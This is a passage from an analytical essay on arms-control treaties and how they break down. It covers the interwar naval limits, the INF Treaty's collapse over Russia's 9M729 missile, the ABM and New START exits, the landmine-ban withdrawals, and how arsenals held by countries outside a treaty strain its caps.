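The powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, so the size of its peacetime army was a poor measure of its strength in war. Aircraft were dual-use. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and British officials saw little distinction between civil and military aviation. France would have accepted such limits only with inspections.

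After the First World War, Allied inspectors checked that Germany was keeping to the Treaty of Versailles limits on its army and air force, and British and French officials thought the system effective. But Germany had accepted the inspectors as a defeated country. Britain did not want to be inspected, because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would lose faith in the promise if it learned how weak Britain was.

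The powers thus limited only what they could watch from outside, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. The theory explains Japan's withdrawal less well. Monitoring was no worse in 1934 than in 1922, and no party left because it had caught another cheating.

### What the limits bought

The Washington Treaty was in force from August 1923 to December 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped ships as promised, and the London Treaty extended their pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Armaments fell from 47.8% of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930. The treaties were only one cause, since Japanese governments of the 1920s were also trying to restore the gold standard and kept total spending almost flat.

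Navies shifted some of their competition to ships whose numbers the Washington Treaty had not limited. They treated the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns as the standard for new cruisers. In the 1920s Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first funded only two. When the London Treaty limited these ships too in 1930, Japan spent more on naval aircraft, which neither treaty limited. It is unclear how much of the money saved on battleships went into other weapons, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that the limits did restrain some arming for over a decade.

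Both sides used the notice period to prepare. In October 1934, before Japan had given notice, its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. This led to the Yamato class, which displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty maximum. The navy knew it could not build as many ships as the United States, so it planned to build better ones. It also expected American battleships to be too small to carry such large guns, because they had to fit through the Panama Canal.

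None of this design work broke the treaty, which banned building oversized ships but not planning them. In January 1936, a Japanese spokesman denied that his country wanted to match the British and American fleets. He may have been right about numbers, but he gave no hint of the giant battleships. Japan later refused to limit the size of battleship guns or to exchange information about construction, as the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* records.

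Japan also prepared to build aircraft carriers beyond its allowance. It laid down two support ships that shipyards could quickly convert into small carriers, and converted them after the limits lapsed.

The other powers prepared more openly. The United States kept building towards its treaty limits, and Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits ended. Japan's withdrawal also ended the freeze on Pacific bases, which had been Japan's main gain from the 1922 treaty. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) had pointed out that the United States would then be free to build air bases within range of Japan.

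Japan laid down the Yamato in November 1937. The ship entered service in December 1941, almost seven years after Japan gave notice of withdrawal and nine days after its carrier-based attack on Pearl Harbor.

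## The collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties. According to the United States, Russia instead stayed in the INF Treaty and secretly developed a missile that the treaty banned. The United States publicly accused Russia of this in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia has always denied violating the treaty.

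### What the treaty banned and destroyed

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer negotiations. The American missiles mattered mainly as a sign of commitment to the allies. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, quote a Pentagon official who never heard anyone discuss targets more specific than Soviet territory. Soviet leaders, however, feared that the missiles could kill them in a surprise attack. Each side could therefore gain by giving up its own missiles if the other did the same.

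The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, both nuclear and conventional, and their launchers. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). No earlier US–Soviet treaty had eliminated a class of weapon that both sides had already deployed.

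Two provisions of the treaty became important later. The first defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test, but a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A single short flight reveals little about how far a cruise missile could go, because it can turn, change height or come down early. The second provision allowed a party to test a sea- or air-launched missile from land at any range, provided it used a fixed launcher that served only for tests and looked different from a combat launcher.

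### Inspections that protected permitted missiles

Both countries kept long-range missiles that the treaty did not limit, and neither wanted foreign inspectors to study them. The negotiators therefore restricted where inspectors could go and what they could measure. Inspectors could visit listed bases, depots, repair sites, and test sites at short notice, but could not search elsewhere. Even the permanent monitors at a missile plant had to stay outside its gate.

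The hardest problem was the SS-25, a permitted Soviet long-range missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20 and sometimes occupied its old bases. Inspectors had to confirm that a canister held the permitted missile without opening the canister. Neutron detectors could distinguish the two because the three warheads of an SS-20 produced a different neutron pattern from the single warhead of an SS-25.

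Inspections ended in May 2001, seven years before Russia first tested the disputed missile. A longer inspection period might not have exposed it. Podvig and Woolf point out that negotiators designed the procedures to confirm the destruction of known missiles, and that they could not establish the range of a new one.

### The 9M729 missile

The disputed missile is the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile launched from a vehicle. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service.

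| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins development, by the US estimate |
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests at Kapustin Yar |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells members of Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | US officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
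| November 2017 | The United States names the missile |
| 20 October 2018 | President Donald Trump says the United States will leave |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice, and both sides suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

The fullest American account of the violation is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters from November 2018. Coats said that Russia had hidden the missile's range by splitting its tests in two:

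1. Russia fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km. This would have been lawful for a missile meant for ships or aircraft.
2. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. This would have been lawful for a short-range ground missile.

Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself. Together they gave Russia a missile that it had tested at long range and could launch from a vehicle. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought Russia had expected those tests to hide the violation.

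Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about the missile tests since 2008 but realised only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. In February 2014, two senators who suspected another reason for the delay had asked whether the administration kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate had debated in 2010. The Congressional Research Service considers it likely that analysts simply needed data from more than a few tests to identify the missile as ground-launched.

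The American case depends on the long and short flights having used the same type of missile. The United States never published its evidence for this, but shared it with some allies. Podvig and Woolf judge that the evidence was convincing "by all indications". In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". By December the alliance's foreign ministers had accepted the American finding outright.

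### Russia's denials and counter-charges

For several years Russia said it had too little information to know which missile the United States meant. It acknowledged the 9M729 only after the United States published its name. Russian officials then said that the missile had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

In January 2019 the Russian military showed the missile's canister to reporters and foreign attachés in Moscow. The missile was about half a metre longer than an older, permitted model, which officers attributed to a bigger warhead and new guidance equipment. They said the missile carried no extra fuel and had a slightly shorter range. They also said no ground-launched missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had exceeded the treaty's limit, which contradicted the American account of the fixed-launcher tests. American and NATO officials stayed away,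 and seeing the canister would not have allowed anyone to check the missile's range.

In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making this accusation, but it can also examine the wreckage. If the figure is right, Russia's claim about the missile's range was false.

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. It had raised the first two as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent them for this dispute.

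- **Target missiles:** The United States tested its missile defences against rockets built from old missile parts, one of which flew about 1,000 km. The treaty allowed old rocket stages for research, and these targets had never carried weapons.
- **Armed drones:** The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift, and a drone arguably fits that wording. The United States replied that a drone is a reusable aircraft that returns to base.
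- **Missile-defence launchers:** In 2016 a US missile-defence site in Romania began operating with a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that navy ships use for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia said the site could fire Tomahawks from land.

The complaint about launchers was the most serious. The United States said the version in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire cruise missiles. It also had the better reading of the treaty, which banned a launcher only if it had launched a ground-launched missile of the forbidden range. But the treaty did not require the two versions to look different, so Russia could not confirm what the United States said. According to Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, the US Army has since built Typhon, a ground launcher that uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This makes Russia's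 worry look more reasonable, though it does not prove that the Romanian launchers could do the same.

### Possible motives

No Russian document about the decision to build the 9M729 is public. Russian officials have complained publicly about the treaty, but any link between those complaints and the missile is an inference.

One of Russia's complaints was that its neighbours, including China, had missiles that the treaty barred it from matching. Anderson and Nelson argue that Russia began violating the treaty in secret after it failed in 2007 to bring other countries into it. That fits the first tests in 2008, but not the American estimate that development had probably begun by the mid-2000s. Russia may have been preparing to cheat while it was still negotiating, or it may have started with a missile for ships, which the treaty allowed, and later changed its plans.

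The missile also had military uses in Europe. A 2018 post on the defence blog romeosquared.eu argues that Russia wanted a precise conventional weapon like the Tomahawk and had little need for another nuclear one. The treaty allowed such missiles at sea but not on land, which favoured the United States, with its large navy, over Russia, a land power with fewer ships. Coats also thought Russia wanted relatively cheap missiles that could hit European military and economic targets and would be hard to destroy. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin threatened to leave the treaty so that he could aim missiles at planned American missile-defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic.

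Russia probably made only a modest military gain by violating the treaty. In 2015 its ships in the Caspian Sea hit targets in Syria more than 1,500 km away with missiles the treaty permitted, so it could already strike at that range. Ground launchers would let it deploy more missiles and hide them better. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

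Resentment may have weakened Russia's commitment to the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted it while Soviet power was declining, and his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He also gave up the SS-23, which Soviet officers said had a range of less than 500 km. The Congressional Research Service reports speculation that the Russian military had wanted to replace its lost missiles since shortly after the signing. But this grievance, like the Japanese navy's anger at its ratio, was many years old when Russia defected, so it does not explain the timing.

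Finally, Russia could expect few consequences from cheating. Inspections had ended, and lawful tests could hide unlawful ones. The United States had also stayed in the ABM Treaty after it found the Krasnoyarsk radar. Russia could have withdrawn from the INF Treaty with six months' notice, but Moscow would then have taken the blame, and the United States would have been free to deploy its own missiles. Coats believed that Russia aimed to keep the United States bound by the treaty while quietly building its own force.

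Russia seems to have wanted the missile because it was militarily useful, and to have cheated instead of leaving the treaty because it expected the consequences to be minor. Both explanations are inferred from circumstantial evidence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department also argued partly from context, citing Russia's earlier complaints about the treaty and its failure to explain the tests.

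### Why the two governments did not settle the dispute

Either party could call a meeting of the treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, but it had not met since 2000. The United States called one for November 2016, three and a half years after first raising the matter with Moscow and a month before Russia deployed the missile. The commission met once more, in December 2017. Otherwise the two governments relied on letters, occasional meetings and public statements. Sokov argues that nobody can know whether the commission could have saved the treaty, because the two sides hardly used it.

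Secrecy made discussion harder. The State Department says it told Russia who made the missile, what vehicle carried it and where it was tested. But Podvig and Woolf note that the United States did not formally identify the missile until late 2017 or publicly describe the violation until a year later. They contrast this with the Krasnoyarsk case, in which both sides at least agreed on what had been built and where.

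The United States had reasons for withholding evidence. According to Coats, Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. A full answer could have helped Russia hide its next missile. The evidence was also hard to present because no single launch proved the violation, and a convincing account would have had to show how analysts matched missiles from different tests. The Diplomat (2018) observes that the split tests help explain why the Obama administration had not released a "smoking gun".

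The Obama administration would not discuss a remedy until Russia admitted the violation, which Podvig and Woolf say Russian leaders were not prepared to do. At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly to a forbidden range if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. American officials refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew.

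She was right about inspecting a missile on the ground, and Russia could have arranged for a demonstration flight to fall short of the missile's full range. The Congressional Research Service had suggested a more useful exchange, in which the United States would list the suspicious tests and Russia would share its flight data from them. But Russia would first have had to acknowledge the tests from the fixed launcher, and Coats said it refused even to answer questions about them.

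By then neither government much wanted to save the treaty. In 2017 Congress had ordered the Pentagon to start developing a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned, and Trump cited China's missiles as a second reason for leaving.

### The detection lag and the response lag

The table counts the detection lag from the first flight tests, because the treaty banned testing and production rather than design work.

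| Event counted as the finding | Detection lag from 2008 | Response lag to 2 August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings to Congress (late 2011) | 3 to 4 years | More than 7½ years |
| First complaint to Russia (May 2013) | About 5 years | About 6 years |
| Public accusation (July 2014) | About 6 years | 5 years |

The public accusation is the safest date to use for detection because it was the first formal finding. It gives a detection lag of about six years and a response lag of five. American officials may have been confident earlier, which would make the detection lag shorter and the response lag longer, but the total would still be about 11 years.

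American intelligence gave useful warning. The United States publicly accused Russia almost two and a half years before Russia deployed the missile, which met Nitze's standard of detecting a violation before the other side has a meaningful force in the field. But the United States did not use that time to change Russia's mind. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that exposure had so far kept Russia from deploying the missile, but Russia deployed it a year later. The Trump administration did not announce economic measures against the missile's makers, or research on an American equivalent, until December 2017. More sensitive monitoring could have shortened the delay before the accusation, but the United States spent the five years after it on diplomacy and a slow decision about how to respond.

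### Deployments since the treaty ended

In 2019 Putin declared a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The United States told its allies that year that Russia had four battalions of the missile, and outside analysts think Russia may since have formed a fifth.

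The moratorium had no inspections, although Putin proposed some in October 2020. American inspectors would have checked that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russians would have visited the missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. In early 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on such missiles, but it left the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine. The moratorium had no negotiated text to bind either side, and a state can revoke a moratorium at any time, according to a 2024 paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

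The US Army took Typhon launchers to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. That same month, it also sent the Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile, abroad for the first time. On 4 August 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry cited such deployments and declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

Russia had already fired a new ballistic missile of the banned range, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Three days before the moratorium ended, Putin said the missile was in serial production. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) puts the Oreshnik's range at about 3,500 km with several warheads.

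The US government says that Russia developed the Oreshnik from the earlier RS-26 missile. The RS-26 stayed outside the INF Treaty because Russia had tested it once to about 5,800 km, which legally made it a long-range missile. Russia then tested it twice to only about 2,050 km. American officials had admitted to senators during the 1988 ratification debate that the treaty allowed such testing. Russia thus did part of the work on the Oreshnik while the treaty was in force, without clearly breaking it.

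In 2024 the United States and Germany agreed that an American battalion would bring long-range missiles to Germany in 2026. According to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre, the battalion was to have Dark Eagle missiles and Typhon launchers with Tomahawks. The Pentagon cancelled the deployment on 1 May 2026, according to EUISS, the European Union's security research institute. Two months later Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own territory. ABC News' *Germany reaches deal with US to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says* (2026) gives their range as about 1,600 km.

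In December 2025 Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus, five kilometres from the Russian border, as the likely base for the Oreshnik missile. By September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief was reporting that units of a Russian brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus (Murdoch 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*).

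## When weapons of countries outside a treaty become a reason to leave it

When President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he complained about China's missiles as well as Russia's. China had never signed the treaty, so it was a non-party, a state that the treaty did not bind and that could not have violated it. Countries outside a treaty also featured in the end of the ABM Treaty and New START, and in five European countries' withdrawals from the ban on landmines.

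### How a third country makes a cap costly

Suppose countries A and B sign a treaty limiting each to 1,000 missiles, and each wants at least 80% as many missiles as all its rivals combined. Both consider country C a rival, and C has not signed the treaty.

| C's missiles | Total facing A | Missiles A wants | Position under the cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 to spare |
| 100 | 1,100 | 880 | 120 to spare |
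| 250 | 1,250 | 1,000 | Exactly enough |
| 500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 200 short |

Once C, which is outside the treaty, has more than 250 missiles, A and B both want to exceed the cap, even if neither has cheated. A cap on AI development agreed by two countries could have the same problem.

If A and B drop the cap, they also react to each other. A builds up to 1,200 missiles, so B wants 1,360, which makes A want 1,488. They stop only when each has 2,000, by which point C's 500 missiles have led them to build 2,000 more in total.

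Adding C to the treaty on equal terms would not solve the problem. Each country would face two rivals with as many missiles as itself, so it would want 1.6 times as many as it had. An equal three-way cap works only if every country is content with half as many missiles as the other two combined.

The result depends on the 80% rule, which real governments may not follow. A country may need few extra missiles when a third country arms if it wants only enough to retaliate after an attack and keeps them on submarines that are hard to find. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States did not need more nuclear weapons than Russia and China combined in order to deter them.

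A government may also exaggerate the threat from weapons held by a country outside the treaty, because blaming an outsider is easier than admitting that it wants the banned weapon itself. Those weapons were a cause of the exit if the government would probably have stayed in the treaty without them. They were a contributing reason if they made leaving more attractive but were not enough by themselves, and only a justification if the government would have left anyway. The best evidence for telling these cases apart is the timing of the exit, what officials said before the decision, and which weapons the state deployed afterwards.

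### Chinese missiles and the INF Treaty

When the INF Treaty took effect in 1988, few other countries had missiles of the kind it banned. Anderson and Nelson cite analyses from the period that found only eight countries able to make missiles with ranges above 300 km on their own or with limited help. By 2017 China had ten types of ballistic missile that the treaty would have banned, six with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km and four with longer ranges. One of those four, the DF-26, can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and attack ships.

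Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles. He said the INF Treaty would have banned most of them if China had been a party. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty Is Outdated* gives his figure as 90%, while a press report reposted by Erickson (2019) gives it as 95%.

Russia complained about other countries' missiles before the United States did. In 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, spoke to American officials about possibly leaving the treaty. In February 2007 President Putin listed North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries that had such missiles. He did not name China, Russia's diplomatic partner, which had more of them than any country he listed.

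Russia then asked whether the United States would agree to end the treaty jointly. The United States refused, but in October 2007 the two governments called at the United Nations for other countries to discuss making the ban global. None joined. China and others considered the missiles important to their security, and the United States and Russia had little to offer in return because they had already destroyed theirs. The Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Counterproductive Decision to “Terminate” the INF Treaty* adds that neither government put serious effort into the idea.

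### Two readings of the American exit

One reading is that the United States left the treaty because Russia cheated. In Trump (2018), *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*, the president cited only Russia's violation as his reason when a reporter asked whether he would pull out. He brought up China later, when asked whether he would build the banned missiles, and said the United States would have to develop them unless Russia, China and others all agreed not to.

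The formal decision also suggests that Russia was the reason for leaving. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States would leave the INF Treaty in six months unless Russia destroyed its illegal missiles, and he set no condition for China. The scholar James Acton, quoted in *Statement on the INF Treaty* (Vaddi and Perkovich, 2019), thought Russia deserved most of the blame, although he criticised Washington for not exploring creative ways to save the treaty.

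The other reading is that China was the main concern and Russia's cheating made it easier to leave. In 2011, three years before Washington publicly accused Russia of cheating, John Bolton argued in a newspaper article that the United States should bring more countries into the treaty or abandon it. In Moscow in October 2018, as Trump's national security adviser, he called the treaty "outmoded, being violated, and being ignored by other countries", according to Reif (2018), *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*. Vaddi complained that the administration had named China as a key reason to withdraw and had no plan to protect Europe from the Russian missile.

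Later deployments fit this reading better. The day after the treaty ended, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place ground-launched missiles in Asia. The Philippines has hosted the Typhon launcher since 2024, and in February 2026 the United States planned to send more (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*). American forces took Typhon launchers to the Japanese island of Kyushu for an exercise in September 2026. The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) describes plans to store them at an American base in Japan afterwards. By contrast, the Pentagon cancelled the planned deployment to Germany in May 2026.

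These deployments are weaker evidence of motive than they appear. The first came almost five years after the United States left the treaty, under a different president, and they depended on which allies would accept the missiles. In 2018 no ally had agreed to host any, and Japan called the planned withdrawal "undesirable". The American military was also divided about whether it needed the missiles. General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States could already hit the Chinese targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

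China's missiles were probably a contributing reason for the US withdrawal. The United States stayed in the treaty for years while China built more of them, and left only after Russia had deployed a banned missile. Russia's violation also allowed NATO to support the withdrawal publicly, which would have been much harder if China's missiles had been the only complaint. But officials who wanted US missiles in Asia had little reason to work hard to save the treaty. If China had had no such missiles, the United States might have negotiated longer over Russia's violation.

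### "Rogue states" and the ABM Treaty

Bolton compared the INF decision with the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. When President George W. Bush gave notice of that withdrawal in December 2001, he said the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states", a term American officials used mainly for North Korea, Iran and Iraq. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The formal notice described the spread of long-range missiles as a threat to American "supreme interests", as the withdrawal clause required.

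The treaty banned any defence of the whole country against missiles, and such a defence had become more useful to the United States. The Soviet Union could have overwhelmed a small missile defence with thousands of warheads, but a country with only a handful of missiles could not. This problem was different from the one in the numerical example, where the treaty leaves a country with too few weapons to match a third country.

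The timing supports Bush's explanation. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. The next month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President Bill Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a defence site in Alaska, but Russia refused. In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

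The defenses the United States built also fit its stated reason for leaving. It began placing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 and had 44 by the end of 2017. The treaty had allowed 100 at a single site, so the United States never exceeded that number, but it did use its new freedom to defend the whole country. Forty-four interceptors could not stop a large Russian attack. After the withdrawal, no president ordered work on a national shield that was also meant to stop missiles from major powers until January 2025.

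None of the "rogue states" had a missile that could reach the American mainland when the United States withdrew. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile 15 years later, in July 2017. The Bush administration had acted on a forecast that put the threat too early but was not baseless.

Third countries were probably the main cause of this exit, because without them the United States would have had much less reason to build a small nationwide defence. But third countries do not fully explain why the United States left instead of continuing to seek an amendment. Many Republicans had disliked the treaty since the 1980s, and Bush had promised missile defences in his 2000 campaign. His administration wanted to test any missile defence it chose without asking Moscow.

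The United States intended its missile defence to counter North Korea, but Russia also reacted to it. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said at the time that it did not threaten Russia's security. According to Anderson and Nelson, the withdrawal was the first of the events that later convinced him and his military leaders that the United States wanted to undermine Russia's nuclear deterrent. A weapon meant to counter a country outside a treaty can thus damage relations with the treaty partner, which cannot be sure how its rival will use the weapon or how much more it will build.

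### New START's suspension and expiry

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Two different groups of countries outside the treaty came up in the arguments over it.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He complained that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while asking to inspect its nuclear bases, and that the West had helped Ukraine attack those bases with drones. He also said that before any return to the treaty, Russia needed to know how British and French nuclear weapons would count. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits but stopped inspections and data exchange.

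The British and French arsenals look like a pretext for Russia's suspension of New START in 2023. Together they had about 500 warheads, close to the number when Russia signed the treaty in 2010. Moscow had asked since the 1970s for these weapons to be counted under treaty limits, and had signed several treaties that didn't count them. The war in Ukraine was new, and most of Putin's complaints concerned it.

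China's arsenal had changed far more. The US Defense Department estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. In 2021 outside researchers using commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. China's whole stockpile would then nearly equal the number of warheads New START let each party deploy. Kroenig and Marine argue that treaties between only the United States and Russia no longer suit a world with three large nuclear powers.

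New START expired on 5 February 2026. It permitted only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so China did not cause the expiry itself. But the two governments could still have negotiated a successor or kept to the limits voluntarily. Putin had offered to observe the central limits for another year, though Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that his offer did not cover the treaty's definitions or verification.

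Accounts of the American response differ. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that Trump turned the offer down and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Lewis and Stein discuss a press report of a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months while talks began. Trump may have refused a public commitment while his envoys reached an informal one. Either way, no negotiations followed. In August, six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all.

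American concern about China was real. In October 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress advised the United States to prepare to deter Russia and China at the same time, and noted that existing plans for American nuclear forces predated China's build-up. Lewis and Stein expected American submarines to begin carrying more warheads after the treaty expired. They also thought the navy could probably reopen the four missile tubes it had disabled on each submarine under the treaty.

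But the United States had not always insisted on including China. The first Trump administration demanded Chinese participation in 2020, when China had only about 200 warheads. That October, it was willing to discuss a one-year extension of New START with Russia alone, in return for a freeze on all warheads. In 2026, the United States again asked for Chinese participation, but did not open negotiations with China or Russia.

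China's build-up therefore contributed to the failure to replace New START. But Russia's war in Ukraine and its suspension of inspections would have made a successor hard to negotiate even if China's arsenal had stayed small.

### States leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states had joined by early 2025, but Russia had not. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced on 1 April that it would prepare to leave, and gave similar reasons.

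| Country | Formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Russia, which is not a party to the landmine ban, clearly caused these withdrawals, but by invading Ukraine rather than by having landmines. It already had millions of mines when the five countries joined the ban, which Finland and Poland did as late as 2012. The five wanted mines to slow down a Russian army that might cross the border, not to match Russia's. In July 2025 Finnish and Lithuanian officials said their countries would begin making mines the following year.

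Norway also borders Russia, which is not a party to the convention, but Norway stayed in because it did not want to weaken the stigma against mines. The convention remained in force for the countries that did not leave.

Ukraine could not leave the same way, because a country that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound by the convention until the war is over. With this rule, the drafters tried to keep the ban in force when states would most want to break it, but they could not make a country under invasion obey. In July 2025, Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, which has no article allowing suspension, and several other parties objected.

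### Why China refuses three-way limits

For years China refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would gladly join if the United States came down to China's level. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones. An equal cap would let China build up to their level, which the United States does not want, and a cap at each country's current level would require China to accept permanent inferiority.

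Inspections are also riskier for China than for its rivals, because a country with fewer missiles depends more on keeping their locations secret. This is a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off. Joining the INF Treaty, which covered shorter-range missiles, would also have required China to give up most of its missile force, while the United States kept its missiles on ships and aircraft.

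China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen for their countries' first three-way summit. They agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their joint statement set out no steps towards arms limits. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) judged that Trump's trip to Asia had produced few tangible results. The three countries already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum that has produced no arms limits since it began in 2010.

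Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, a possible sign that China's position had softened. But that same morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would reduce its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, so China may still hold to the demand in private. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 of its roughly 3,700 unretired warheads, still well over twice the 2024 estimate for China.

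### What treaty drafters can do about non-parties

An accession clause lets other countries join a treaty later. The original parties give up almost nothing by including one, but it does not give other countries a reason to join. The 2007 appeal for other countries to join the INF Treaty failed because China would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles for no clear benefit, and a better clause would not have changed that.

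A treaty can also let its parties raise a cap if a country not bound by it builds more weapons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed Britain, the United States or Japan to exceed the tonnage limits if new ships built by a country outside those limits threatened its security, and the other two could then make proportionate increases. Britain wanted this protection because France and Italy had not accepted the limits. The naval treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 if Japan did not agree to the smaller size by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. In 1938 the parties also raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because they suspected that Japan was building larger ones.

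These clauses let the parties adjust without leaving the agreement or accusing one another of cheating. But each time the limits rose to match Japan, they restrained the parties less. In the example of countries A, B and C, the cap would have to double to 2,000 to satisfy both A and B. An adjustable cap works better if A can answer C with weapons that do not threaten B, such as short-range missiles based far from B's territory.

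Anderson and Nelson recommend that future treaties include regular reviews, which would at least bring such problems up early. The INF Treaty had none, so its parties had no scheduled occasion to discuss whether a global ban still suited them as Asian arsenals grew.

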